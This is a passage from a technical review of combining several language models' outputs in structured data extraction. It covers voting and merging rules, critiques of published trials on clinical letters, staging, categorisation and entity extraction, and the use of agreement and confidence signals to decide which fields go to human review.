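It can also end in a tie. In the pathology example, any two of the three records differ on two fields, so all three are equally close and the tie rule determines which one is chosen.

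### Voting in order and computing by rule

Another remedy is to settle some fields first and use them to constrain the rest. Suppose five models extract whether lymph nodes are involved and, if so, how many. Three output yes, with counts of 2, 2 and 3. The other two output no, with null for the count. In a vote over all five counts, 2 and null tie, and the merged record might state that nodes are involved without giving a number. Both nulls depend on the answer no, which lost the vote on the first field. Restricting the second vote to the three models that output yes gives 2.

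Na and Kim (2026), in *ReviewMap*, used this rule to label 17,654 comments from peer reviews of scientific papers. Three models classified each comment as either assessing the paper's claims and methods or judging the value of its contribution. Each type had its own yes-or-no questions, and only models that had chosen the winning type could vote on the answers. An answer needed at least two matching votes. The software marked any other answer "unresolved", and 1,115 comments (6%) had at least one unresolved answer.

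This keeps follow-up questions consistent with the first answer, but not necessarily with one another. Na and Kim's instructions require every assessment to concern a specific claim, a general standard, or both. The models voted on these two questions separately, and 40 comments got "no" to both. Some models also broke the rule in their own answers, so voting did not cause all of these contradictions. Qwen 3.5 broke it 134 to 175 times per run.

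If a field follows entirely from others, the software can compute it instead of taking a vote on it. In the pathology example, "yes" wins the votes on invasion and node involvement, so the software sets the "both" field to yes. List and Pettit call this the *premise-driven* approach, while the *conclusion-driven* approach uses only the vote on the conclusion.

The two approaches make different errors. Suppose each of three models is right about invasion 80% of the time and about nodes 80% of the time, with independent errors, and bases its answer for "both" on those two answers. The table shows how often each approach gets "both" right.

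| True situation | Computed from the two votes | Direct vote on "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion and nodes | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Only one of them | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Computing the field from the merged readings of invasion and nodes finds more of the true cases than voting on the field directly, but it also gives more false alarms. To correctly answer "yes" directly, a model must be right about both facts, whereas the computed answer can combine one model's correct reading of the invasion with another's correct reading of the nodes.

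The computed answer can even overturn a unanimous vote. List and Pettit describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device, which is worthwhile only if three conditions all hold. Two workers accept each condition, but each worker rejects a different one, so all three oppose the purchase. Yet the decision computed from the majority view on each condition is to buy the device. In a medical record, if the computed result contradicts every model's own answer, that is a good reason to check the document again.

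Computing a field works best when other fields fully define its value. An invoice total is different because the supplier prints it on the page. Extracting both the total and the individual amounts is better, because if the amounts don't add up to the total, one of the values is wrong. Replacing the printed total with a computed one would hide the error.

### Having a model merge the records

Another language model can also merge the records, as the aggregator does in mixture-of-agents. LLM-Blender, which Lynch and colleagues describe, selects the best of several models' answers and merges them into one. It requires training additional models, but a general-purpose model can do the same job from written instructions.

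A merging model can use information that a vote ignores. If it also receives the letter, it can identify 22 mm as the size of the whole lesion and choose 17 mm, even though two of the three records give a different value. It can also detect that ramipril is listed among the drugs the patient has stopped.

But the final record then depends on one model's judgment. If that model is weak at the task, merging can lower accuracy, as probably happened in Li and colleagues' mathematics test. The model may also make the same misreading as the majority, change fields on which every member agreed, or write a value that none of them returned. If it receives only the records and not the letter, it has little basis for choosing values beyond the votes and what seems plausible.

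Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues gave models a narrower role. On scanned forms, the adjudicator saw only the fields the vote had left in dispute, and it had to inspect the page before deciding. For other documents, two coding agents separately examined each disagreement and classified it as a model's mistake, an ambiguity in the schema or impossible to resolve. A disputed value could enter the reference without human review only if both agents were confident that the disagreement was a model's mistake. When an ambiguous field description caused the disagreement, the researchers rewrote it and ran the systems again. A merging model that always had to return a value would have hidden that ambiguity.

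## What trials of extraction have found

Most comparisons so far have used exam questions or short judgments. Fewer have used real documents, and some of those do not report how each model did alone. The tasks in these document trials range from copying a date out of a letter to judging how serious a complication was, and the gain from combining models also varies widely.

### Thirty letters from a multiple sclerosis clinic

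Poser and colleagues ran the trial closest to everyday extraction. They analysed 18 fields in each of 30 letters written by eight neurologists at one German hospital, 540 values in all. Some fields, such as the diagnosis, need only copying, while others need judgment, such as how far a patient can walk when the letter does not say so directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and o3-mini received the same prompt, and any value that at least two of them returned became the consensus. None of the three made an error on the diagnosis or on three laboratory results. The table shows the number of errors on the other 14 fields.

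| Field | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Pro | o3-mini | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease course | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Date of first symptoms | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Date of diagnosis | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Disability score | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Date of last MRI scan | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Disease activity on MRI | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretation of the MRI report | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Current immunotherapy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
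| Start of current immunotherapy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Previous immunotherapies | 12 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| Other diagnoses | 8 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Other medication | 5 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Walking distance | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Walking aid | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 58 | 60 | 52 | 36 |

The consensus helped most on the three MRI fields, where the individual models made 9, 7 and 8 errors and the consensus made 2. The models must have made errors on different letters or given different wrong answers on the same ones.

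Voting did not reduce errors on current immunotherapy (the drug that controls the disease). Each member made two errors, and so did the consensus. A wrong consensus requires two members to return the same wrong value, so the members must have shared most of these errors. The researchers also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which made two errors each on this field, while the neurologists who extracted the same data made none. All five models probably made their errors on the same two letters.

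o3-mini was far better than the other two models at extracting previous immunotherapies and other diagnoses, but they sometimes outvoted it, and the consensus made one more error than o3-mini on each of these fields. On the date of first symptoms, the consensus and o3-mini each made three errors.

Each of the 36 wrong values in the consensus required at least two members to give the same wrong answer, so at least 72 of the members' 170 errors, or 42%, exactly matched another member's.

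Using whichever of the three models did best on each field, without voting, would have left 37 errors, one more than the consensus. The paper does not make this comparison, but its field counts allow it. The consensus made fewer errors than the best model for the field on five fields, more on five and the same number on eight. The comparison favours the field-by-field choice, because it uses the same 30 letters to choose the models and to score them. Still, much of the consensus's advantage over o3-mini came from o3-mini's weakness on one field, other medication, which accounted for seven of the 16 errors that separate them.

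That weakness may be partly an effect of the prompt. The researchers revised their prompt through nine rounds, checking it against the same letters each time. The final version listed active substances with their trade names and told the models to return only the active substance. Errors on current immunotherapy then fell from 33 to 6 across the three members, a larger improvement than the vote made on any field. But o3-mini's errors on other medication rose from 5 to 11, though at a temperature of 0.7 some of that rise could be chance. The vote may have been correcting errors that the new prompt introduced.

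The scoring also favours the consensus, because it does not count the three values on which no two models agreed as errors. Counting them would give the consensus 39 errors, still 25% fewer than o3-mini. The stricter count, which left the consensus with eight "true errors", gave the neurologists 11. The researchers applied it only to the consensus and the neurologists, so it is unknown how many of o3-mini's 52 deviations were true errors, and the figure of eight cannot show that voting reduced them. The difference between the consensus and the neurologists was well within chance, but the sample was too small to show that the two are equally good.

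The neurologists had seen the models' first answers before extracting their own values, and the reference was based partly on their work. This could have biased the reference towards the models' answers, but it gives the consensus no obvious advantage over the individual models. The comparison of 36 errors with 52 is therefore the most reliable part of the trial, though it comes from a single clinic.

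### Grading complications after liver surgery

A larger trial found a much smaller gain. The Clavien-Dindo scale grades a surgical complication by the treatment it required, with eight grades from 0 (no complication) to V (death). Hospitals rarely record the grade, so someone has to infer it from the discharge letter. *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters* (Warmer, Arzideh and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with downloadable weights on this task, using 650 letters from one centre. The vote took the most common grade or, in a tie, whichever grade came first.

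| | Correct grade | Letters misjudged by three or more grades |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.5% | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.2% | 23 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 76.8% | 23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9% | 13 |
| Vote of the four | 78.6% | 14 |

The vote was 1.1 points more accurate than its best member, a difference of about seven letters. If four members with this average accuracy had erred independently, the vote would have been right on at least 86% of the letters, even if wrong answers matched and half of all ties were resolved incorrectly. The actual vote was only two points more accurate than the average member, which is at most about a fifth of the gain that independent errors would have allowed.

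Models can easily make the same mistake on such a scale. Between 56% and 72% of each model's errors were off by a single grade, which leaves only one or two likely wrong answers for a given letter. One surgeon set the reference grades for all the letters, and a second regraded 65 of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be defensible grades.

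In the trial by Warmer and colleagues, a vote among four models was wrong by three or more grades on 14 letters. The individual models averaged 18 such errors, but Qwen3 made only 12 and Llama 13, so voting did not reduce large errors compared with using the best model. The paper reports a reduction from 41 letters to 14, but the 41 includes every letter on which at least one of the four models made a large error. It is not a fair baseline because no single model made that many.

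Seven of the 41 letters described an endoscopic procedure on the bile ducts after the operation, and some models treated it as part of the planned cancer treatment instead of as a complication. Qwen3 misjudged five of these letters by at least three grades, GPT-OSS six and Ministral five, so a vote would usually repeat the mistake. Only GPT-OSS and Ministral made large errors because of long monitoring in intensive care, on six letters each, so the other two models could at least force a tie.

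Adding GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro raised the vote's accuracy to 79.4%, the highest in the study. Because of cost and access, the researchers ran these two models on only 50 letters, chosen to contain roughly equal numbers of each grade. Accuracy on 50 letters can only be a multiple of 2%, so the 79.4% must come from the full set, with four models voting on most letters and six on those 50. The two extra models would then have added about five correct letters.

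GPT-5.1 and Gemini each scored 78% on 50 letters, but these scores can't be fairly compared with the vote's score on the full set. The open models scored only 60% to 70% on the same 50, so these letters were much harder than the full set. The paper does not compare a vote of all six models with GPT-5.1 alone on those 50 letters, which is the comparison that matters. In a simpler test of separating minor from major complications, the four-model vote was right on 94.8% of letters and the best open model on 94.0%. Adding GPT-5.1 and Gemini did not change the vote's score.

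### Repeated runs against a two-model panel

Only one of these trials compared repeated runs of one model with a mixture of models, and it changed too many other things to show which is better. Lung cancer staging assigns a T code for the size and local spread of the tumour, an N code for the lymph nodes and an M code for distant spread. Yeh, Chen and colleagues entered several systems in a competition to extract these codes, and two of the systems took first and second place (*Large language model ensemble for automated TNM staging from radiology reports*, 2026).

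The winning system ran GPT-4o three times on each report. Each run used a new random set of seven worked examples, with explanations that GPT-4o had written earlier. The system then combined the three outputs by voting separately on T, N and M. The runner-up had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each assess the report, then used GPT-4o to write the final answer from both assessments. The researchers had planned five assessments per report but cut them to two to save money.

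| | Three runs of GPT-4o | GPT-4o and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| T correct | 70.4% | 72.8% |
| N correct | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| M correct | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| All three correct | 65.4% | 63.0% |

The overall difference is 53 fully correct records against 51, out of 81 test reports. The 95% interval around each score extends more than ten percentage points in either direction. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the 81 reports describe only nine patients' cases, each written up by nine radiologists, and a model that has trouble with one case can get several reports wrong.

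The prompts also differed. Clinicians helped write the winning system's prompt, while an automatic optimiser wrote the panel's and used up half of the training reports to check its progress. Yeh and colleagues think this contributed to the panel's poor result on M. One category of distant spread had no training examples, and of the ten test reports in that category, the winning system got four right and the panel got two.

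Neither the repeated runs nor the panel solved the main difficulty, which was recognising T4 tumours (the most advanced category). Of the 44 reports with a T4 tumour, the repeated runs missed 19 and the panel missed 18, and these misses made up most of each system's T errors. The labelling of uncertain findings was a likely source of confusion. When a training report mentioned "possible invasion" of an artery, the annotators ignored the possibility and graded the tumour by size, but two clinicians on the team would have called it T4. A model that reads such phrases differently from the annotators will do so on most runs, and a second model may well do the same.

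A third entry from the team shows that the number of votes mattered little compared with the prompt. It ran GPT-4o five times without worked examples, had the model choose among the results, and got 53.1% of records fully correct, 12 points below the system with only three runs. The paper gives no test score for a single run of the winning prompt, so it is unknown how much voting contributed to the 65.4%. The researchers chose the number of runs and examples on a separate set of 54 reports, where the system reached 91%. The drop to 65% on new cases is far larger than any difference between the two methods.

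### An implausibly large gain in text categorisation

*Majority Rules* (Kamen and Kamen, 2025) reports the largest gain. Ten models assigned 8,660 texts to categories from an advertising industry list of 698. A text can belong to several categories, so the task resembles filling a list field. The best single model, Claude 3.5, had an F1 of 0.55. Two models together reached 0.73, three 0.76, five 0.82, seven 0.85 and all ten 0.92.

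Some gain is likely, because the single models assigned far too many categories (precision 0.33 to 0.47, recall 0.60 to 0.87). Requiring several models to agree on a category should remove many of the incorrect ones, as it did with the rules that Zhang, Feng and colleagues extracted from 5G standards.

But Kamen and Kamen chose their agreement threshold on the same 8,660 texts they used for the final scores. F1 ranged from 0.58 to 0.92 depending on the threshold, and they reported the highest score. The single models had no threshold to adjust, so a fairer baseline would have let each one drop its least certain categories.

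The reported numbers also conflict with the paper's own formulas. It scores a category as

relevance = share of models naming it × (its depth in the list ÷ the greatest depth) × closeness to the other models' categories

and keeps it if the result is at least 0.65. No factor can exceed 1, so the score cannot exceed the share of models that named the category. In the worked example, six of the ten models name "Young Adult Literature". Its relevance can be at most 0.60, which is too low to keep it, yet the paper gives 0.79 and counts the category as a success. "Fiction" gets a perfect 1.00 although only nine models named it.

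The accuracy figures have a similar fault. The paper defines accuracy as the number of correct categories divided by the number of categories that either the system or the expert assigned. By this definition accuracy cannot exceed recall, but at the strictest threshold the paper reports an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.45. The software may have used different formulas from the printed ones. Until someone reproduces the result, it supports the claim that agreement removes false list items but does not establish the size of the improvement.

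### Pooling entities and relations

A combination can also keep everything that any model returns, without requiring agreement as voting does. Qiu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DocIE@XLLM25*, won a shared task this way. The task was to find the entities in a document (people, organisations and so on), give each one a type and list the relations between them. Their system sent the same prompt to three models, pooled the outputs and removed duplicates. The table gives F1 scores (0 to 100) on the development set. The organisers scored relations in two modes, one stricter than the other.

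| | Entities found | Entities with type | Relations | Relations, strict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 32.39 | 14.34 | 16.23 | 10.53 | 18.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.89 | 24.76 | 19.73 | 9.03 | 21.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.04 | 33.16 | 17.63 | 2.15 | 23.50 |
| Gemini and o3-mini | 44.47 | 28.09 | 22.59 | 7.97 | 25.78 |
| All three | 43.34 | 27.36 | 22.73 | 8.46 | 25.47 |

Pooling two models raised the average by 2.3 points over the best member, and adding the third lowered it slightly. Pooling found more entities but typed them less accurately, and the typing score fell from 33.16 to 27.36 with all three models. This is expected when nobody resolves conflicts. If one model calls a name an organisation and another calls it a place, the two entries are not duplicates, so the pooled list keeps both, and at least one is usually wrong. On strict relations, pooling all three models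 was less accurate than using o3-mini or DeepSeek alone.

As with the clinic letters, assigning each task to a single model would have done about as well as pooling. Taking entities from Gemini and relations from DeepSeek gives an average of 25.74, almost exactly the score of the best pool. Gemini was good at entities but poor at strict relations, so the gain in the average came largely from improving on its relations.

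Changing the prompt had effects of similar size. When Qiu and colleagues added an instruction about the output format to DeepSeek's prompt, its score on relations fell from 26.71 to 19.73. No pool scored as high as 26.71.

On the final evaluation set, the three-model pool averaged 27.06 and the runner-up scored 22.49. The paper reports that three models did best on that set but gives no single-model scores for it. The runner-up was also an ensemble. In a separate paper, *DocIE@XLLM25*, Le, Dinh Thien and colleagues (2025) combined three models to decide on the entities, then had one of them, Qwen-2.5-32B, write the relations. Two ensembles at the top of a leaderboard are weak evidence for combining models, because the teams also differed in their prompts and choice of models.

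### When another remedy did as well

*What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) directly compared combining models with improving the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini extracted data from 58 reports of clinical trials on high blood pressure, diabetes and bone disease. The study tested four strategies: a general prompt, a second pass in which the model reviewed its own answers, a merger of all three models' outputs, and prompts written for each medical topic.

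Gemini merged the three models' outputs by fixed rules, without seeing the original reports. It kept a value that two models agreed on. If all three differed, it kept the value with the highest stated confidence, or the most complete value if there were no confidence ratings.

Tailored prompts worked best and raised recall by up to 15%. All three models were usually right about what they returned, but their main fault was leaving out much of what the schema asked for. A majority rule is poorly suited to correcting omissions, whereas a prompt that names the outcomes to look for can help all three models at once. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak found, however, that merging let weaker models fill gaps in their output, and they describe merging and tailored prompts as complementary. The scoring was awkward because Gemini, one of the three models, also merged the outputs and compared the results with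 the reference, although it did not know which model had produced which answer.

Outside extraction, *From Small to Large* (2026) found no gain from having twelve models vote on answers to medical questions. The vote was right on 88.0% of the questions and the best single model on 88.3%, a difference within chance. The researchers then tried every possible group of the models, and the best group of four reached 89.4%. They picked that group from 495 groups of four after seeing the answers, so a user choosing in advance should expect a gain of less than 1.1 points over the best single model.

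### The results side by side

The table puts the main trials together. The scores use different measures, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Trial and task | Members alone | Best member | Ensemble | Sample | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poser and colleagues: clinic letters, values correct | 88.9% to 90.4% | 90.4% | 93.3% | 30 letters, 540 values | Prompt tuned on the test letters |
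| Warmer and colleagues: surgical complications, grade correct | 74.9% to 77.5% | 77.5% | 78.6% | 650 letters | One surgeon's grades as the reference |
| Yeh and colleagues: cancer staging, whole record correct | Not reported | Not reported | 65.4% (repeated runs), 63.0% (two models) | 81 reports on nine cases | Prompts differed between systems |
| Kamen and Kamen: text categories, F1 | 0.39 to 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 8,660 texts | Threshold chosen on the test texts; figures conflict with formulas |
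| Qiu and colleagues: entities and relations, average F1 | 18.4 to 23.5 | 23.5 | 25.8 (two models), 25.5 (three) | Development set, number of documents not given | Best pool chosen on the set that scored it |

The results mostly fit the theory. In all four trials that report their members' scores, the ensemble beat both the average member and the best member on the main measure, but its margin over the best member varied widely. Voting removed 31% of the best member's errors in the trial on clinic letters and only 5% in the trial on surgical complications. Unequal accuracy cannot explain much of this difference, because in both trials the members were within three points of one another. The most likely explanation is that the models' errors overlapped more in the surgical trial. The clinic schema mixed many kinds of fields, and the models were weak on different ones. In the surgical trial,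 every letter required the same difficult judgment, and the models tended to get it wrong in the same direction.

In the two trials that report scores by field or subtask, using the best model for each one would have matched the ensemble almost exactly. Neither trial tested this on new documents, where the advantage of choosing models in hindsight would disappear. An ensemble should still have to beat this baseline, because the baseline needs no vote and can require fewer queries.

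The trials don't settle whether combining different models gives more accurate extraction than combining repeated samples of the best one. Settling it would take a comparison with the same prompt and the same number of answers on each side, and far more than nine cases. The trials also used models from 2025 or earlier. Today's models make fewer errors, so a vote among them has fewer to remove. It may also remove a smaller share of them, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models choose the same wrong answers more often.

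## Using agreement to decide what to accept

A vote returns an answer for every field, even when the models barely agree. Software can instead accept a field only when the models agree and send the rest to a person. In Poser and colleagues' trial, for example, the three values on which no two models agreed would have gone to a clinician. *Coverage* is the share of fields the software accepts without review. The aim is high coverage with few errors among the accepted fields.

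### The error left among agreed answers

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of fields, and when both are wrong they return the same wrong value 60% of the time. They agree when both are right or when their wrong values match, so

error among agreed fields = cd/(a + cd)

where a is the share of fields on which both are right, d is the share on which both are wrong, and c is the chance that two wrong values match.

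If the models err independently, both are right on 81% of fields (a) and both are wrong on 1% (d). They agree on 81.6% of fields, and about 0.7% of those (0.6/81.6) are wrong. At an error correlation of 0.4, close to what Kohli and Chen measured between different models, d rises to 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6% and a to 84.6%. The models agree on 87.4% of fields, and about 3.2% of those are wrong.

| Error correlation | Coverage | Error among accepted fields | Wrong values accepted per 1,000 fields |
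|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 6 |
| 0.2 | 84.5% | 2.0% | 17 |
| 0.4 | 87.4% | 3.2% | 28 |
| 0.6 | 90.2% | 4.3% | 38 |
| 0.8 | 93.1% | 5.3% | 49 |

Coverage rises with error, so comparing pairs of models only by how often they agree tends to favor pairs that make the same mistakes.

Even when the models' errors are correlated, disagreement is a good guide to which fields a reviewer should check. At a correlation of 0.4, a person who correctly resolves the 12.6% of fields on which the models disagree reduces the error over all fields from 10% to 2.8%. Correcting the same number of fields chosen at random from one model's output would reduce it only to 8.7%.

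Requiring more models to agree lowers the error slowly if some fields are hard for all of them. In the earlier example, in which a tenth of the yes-or-no fields are hard, two models agree on 93.5% of fields and are wrong on 7.2% of those, while five models all agree on 85.1% and are wrong on 4.4% of those. This is consistent with Kohli's finding that nine judges who all gave the same label were right only 90.9% of the time.

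### Unanimity, supermajority and plurality

With five models, unanimity requires five matching answers and a majority requires three. A *supermajority* sets a threshold between those, such as four, and a plurality can require as few as two. Each looser rule accepts everything the stricter ones accept, plus some fields on which the models disagreed more.

*Automated structured data extraction from intraoperative echocardiography reports using large language models* (MacKay, Goldfinger and colleagues, 2025) compared these four rules on 600 reports of heart ultrasounds performed during surgery. Five open models extracted three values: how much blood the left ventricle ejects with each beat, how well the right ventricle contracts, and how badly the tricuspid valve leaks.

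| | Before the surgical repair | After the surgical repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, consensus accuracy | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Plurality, raw accuracy | 96.1% | 93.7% |

The two rows appear to have different denominators. Consensus accuracy evidently covers only the values that a rule accepts, while raw accuracy also counts unfilled values as failures. Unanimity cannot extract more correct values than plurality, because any correct answer that all five models give also wins a plurality vote. It accepts fewer wrong values but leaves more values for a person.

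With the same models, the unanimous rule's error rate was 0.6% for findings before the repair and 2.1% for findings after it. An error rate measured on one part of a document may therefore not hold for another.

How much error is tolerable depends on how the data will be used. In a follow-up study, *Proof-of-Concept Automated Framework for Intraoperative Transesophageal Echocardiography*, Chan, Goldfinger and colleagues (2026) used the ensemble to label 6,400 reports for training a model that interprets ultrasound video, but they extracted the values by hand for the 500 reports used to test that model. A few wrong labels among thousands of training examples may do little harm, but wrong labels in a test set distort the measured accuracy.

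### Agreement by type of field

A study of scientific articles shows the relation between coverage and error more clearly. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) had four models (Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonar Pro and GPT 5.2) extract 22 variables from 91 articles about AI in brain imaging. They compared the answers with an expert reference twice, first for an exact match and then for the same meaning. The table shows the results of applying three rules to 1,994 values. For the two looser rules, the last column is calculated from the study's results at each level of agreement.

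| Accept a value when | Coverage | Error by exact match | Error by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models agree | 45.6% | 14.2% | 4.7% |
| At least three agree | 62.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% |
| One answer has the most votes | 78.3% | 32.7% | 14.3% |

On the remaining 21.7% of values, the models either split two against two or gave four different answers.

Of the 129 unanimous answers that did not match the reference exactly, 86 differed only in wording, and 43 were still wrong when the reviewers compared meanings. Wording also caused needless disagreement. When all four answers differed, one of them matched the reference exactly in 22.3% of cases, but at least one had the right meaning in 96.2%. Better normalisation before the comparison would probably have let the software accept many of these values. For those it still sent to review, a person could usually pick the right answer from the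 four candidates instead of searching the article.

Before the analysis, the researchers also sorted the variables into three levels of complexity. The table shows how often the most common answer matched the reference exactly, with the number of values in brackets.

| Models agreeing | Low complexity | Medium complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 96.6% (524) | 73.2% (365) | 38.1% (21) |
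| Three | 83.5% (85) | 56.8% (155) | 16.7% (90) |
| Two | 72.7% (11) | 34.4% (131) | 23.5% (179) |

Three matching answers on a simple variable were more reliable than four on a variable of medium complexity, so a single threshold for the whole schema would accept the wrong fields. Accepting only unanimous answers on simple variables reduced the exact-match error to 3.4%, but coverage fell to 26.3%.

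The figures for the harder variables need caution. The models agreed unanimously on only 21 high-complexity values, so the 38.1% could plausibly be anything from 21% to 59%. The breakdown by complexity also counts only exact matches, and some mismatches came from the reference. For example, the models agreed closely on the type of AI used in each article, but the reference labels were in a different format. The models agreed more with one another than with the reference, which Sanlier and colleagues interpret as a sign of shared errors. Shared errors probably explain part of this, but a difference in label format would have the same effect.

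The researchers in the brain imaging study estimate that accepting unanimous answers and quickly checking those with three votes would cut reviewers' work by about 59%. This assumes that a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full review, which they did not measure. One rough figure from practice comes from *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026), which describes an invoice system that can run several models in parallel and flag their disagreements. Reviewers spent about 45 seconds on a flagged document, compared with 120 seconds to process one by hand. If a quick check took the same fraction of a full review (0.375), the saving in the brain imaging study would be 56%. Neither estimate accounts for the consequences of wrong values that nobody reviews.

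### What 60 clean samples prove

Estimating the error among agreed fields requires checking some of them by hand, and a small check proves little. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, built a scored dataset from French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906. The method has two layers:

1. Two models read each page. The software accepts the fields on which they agree, and a person resolves the others.
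2. A second pair of models and another person do the same. A final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

The first pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL, and the second was Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4. The finished dataset has 13,595 fields, and the final reviewer corrected 991 of them, about 7%. Yi then randomly chose one agreed field from each of the 60 columns of print, and a person checked all 60 against the page and found no errors.

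If a share p of agreed fields is wrong, the chance that 60 random ones are all correct is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 4.9%, so finding no errors in the sample rules out error rates above about 5% with 95% confidence. The first pair of models agreed on 11,294 fields, so an error rate just under the limit would mean about 550 wrong values. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 randomly chosen fields with no errors, and showing that it is below 0.5% would take 598.

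Yi expected a much lower rate, reasoning that the models' errors were independent. On a test page, the first two models had word error rates of 8.7% and 4.4%. Multiplying these gives 0.4%, which Yi treats as an upper limit on the share of fields where both return the same wrong value. But the product is a limit only if the errors are not positively correlated. At a correlation of 0.4, both models would be wrong on 2.7% of fields. Even if 2.7% of the agreed fields were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors about one time in five, so it cannot distinguish between the two estimates.

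Two errors among the test page's 380 fields got through both layers. In one, the page printed "Taibout" with a hyphen at a line break, and three of the four models read it as "Taitbout". They may have supplied a familiar name, since there is a Rue Taitbout in Paris. The first pair agreed on this reading, so nobody checked it. The second pair disagreed, but the person resolving the dispute also chose "Taitbout". The two results then matched, so the final reviewer never saw the field. In the other error, a faint accent on the surname "Douvillé" looked like a speck of dirt, and the final reviewer saw the field but overlooked the accent.

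The dataset's coverage is also inflated, because Yi kept only 60 of the 210 sampled columns, partly by requiring high agreement. The two pairs of models agreed on 87.6% and 85.6% of fields in those 60 columns, but on 79.7% and 75.1% across all 210. Someone who had to process every page should expect rates closer to those for all 210.

### False agreement

Gorbett and colleagues use the term *false agreement* for two models accepting the same false claim. By the earlier formula for the chance that both models err, its rate is the product of their error rates (the independent term) plus a correlation term. This is why pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation in their study from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed false agreement. To rule out differences in accuracy between families, the researchers repeated the comparison with the three families that had more than one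 model. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation term fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, while the independent term rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%, so testing particular pairs is more useful than choosing models by family.

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some exists without this knowledge. They write pairs of claims in which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error. The proportion of pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on false agreement.

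Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the lower bound is 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's two answers are wrong but consistent with each other, so comparing them cannot reveal the error.

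The researchers applied the method to 15 open models after adjusting for the models' tendency to answer "yes" too often. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. Contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. On a set of simple factual statements, less than 3% were false. The models answered without reasoning first, so these figures may not apply to current models doing extraction.

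The bound works in only one direction, because a model that never contradicts itself can still be wrong. The researchers prove that, without further assumptions, no number of unlabelled answers can show that false agreement is rare, so a scored sample is needed.

The same test could apply to extraction. For the example letter, we could ask each model separately whether the letter lists ramipril as a current drug and whether it does not. Exactly one of these statements is true. The pair "the patient takes ramipril" and "the patient has stopped ramipril" would not work, because a letter that never mentions the drug supports neither.

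### Other signals of confidence

Disagreement between models can reveal doubtful fields, and so can the probabilities that a single model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Researchers often compare such signals by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one.

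In *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), Kumar, of the software company Perfios, compared several signals of error on invoice fields that GPT-4o had extracted, about a quarter of them wrongly. Kumar used two prompts. The first asks for the value of a particular field, which encourages the model to supply something even when the field is absent. The second asks the model to list the values it finds in the document, which makes it more likely to miss inconspicuous ones. If the first produces a value and the second doesn't, the model may have invented it.

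| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.692 |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five samples of the first prompt | 0.744 |
| Classifier using agreement between the two prompts | 0.828 |
| Classifier using token probabilities from both prompts | 0.880 |
| Classifier using the match with the scanned text and its legibility | 0.896 |
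| Classifier using everything except the second prompt | 0.911 |
| Classifier using everything | 0.928 |

Agreement between the two prompts was a better signal than agreement among repeated samples, and it needed two queries instead of five. Part of the difference may come from training, since Kumar fitted the classifiers on 1,072 scored fields but used the first three signals without fitting them. Training also explains much of the improvement in token probabilities as a signal. Their plain average did poorly, but a classifier that also used the least likely tokens and the spread of the probabilities did better than one that used agreement alone.

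Adding the second prompt to all the other signals raised the AUC by only 0.017, which could be due to chance, since the test set had only about 70 wrong fields. It improved the trade-off between coverage and error more, cutting the error rate among accepted fields from 6.5% to 4.3%, averaged over all levels of coverage. Kumar did not test a second model in place of the second prompt, so it is unclear which would be the better use of an extra query.

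Token probabilities are least useful when a model is confidently wrong. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested signals based on *entropy*, a measure of how widely a model's probability is spread over possible answers. On one set of biomedical questions, using these signals to bring the error rate down to 15% meant rejecting nearly every answer. Adding a classifier trained to predict whether answers are correct made low error rates achievable.

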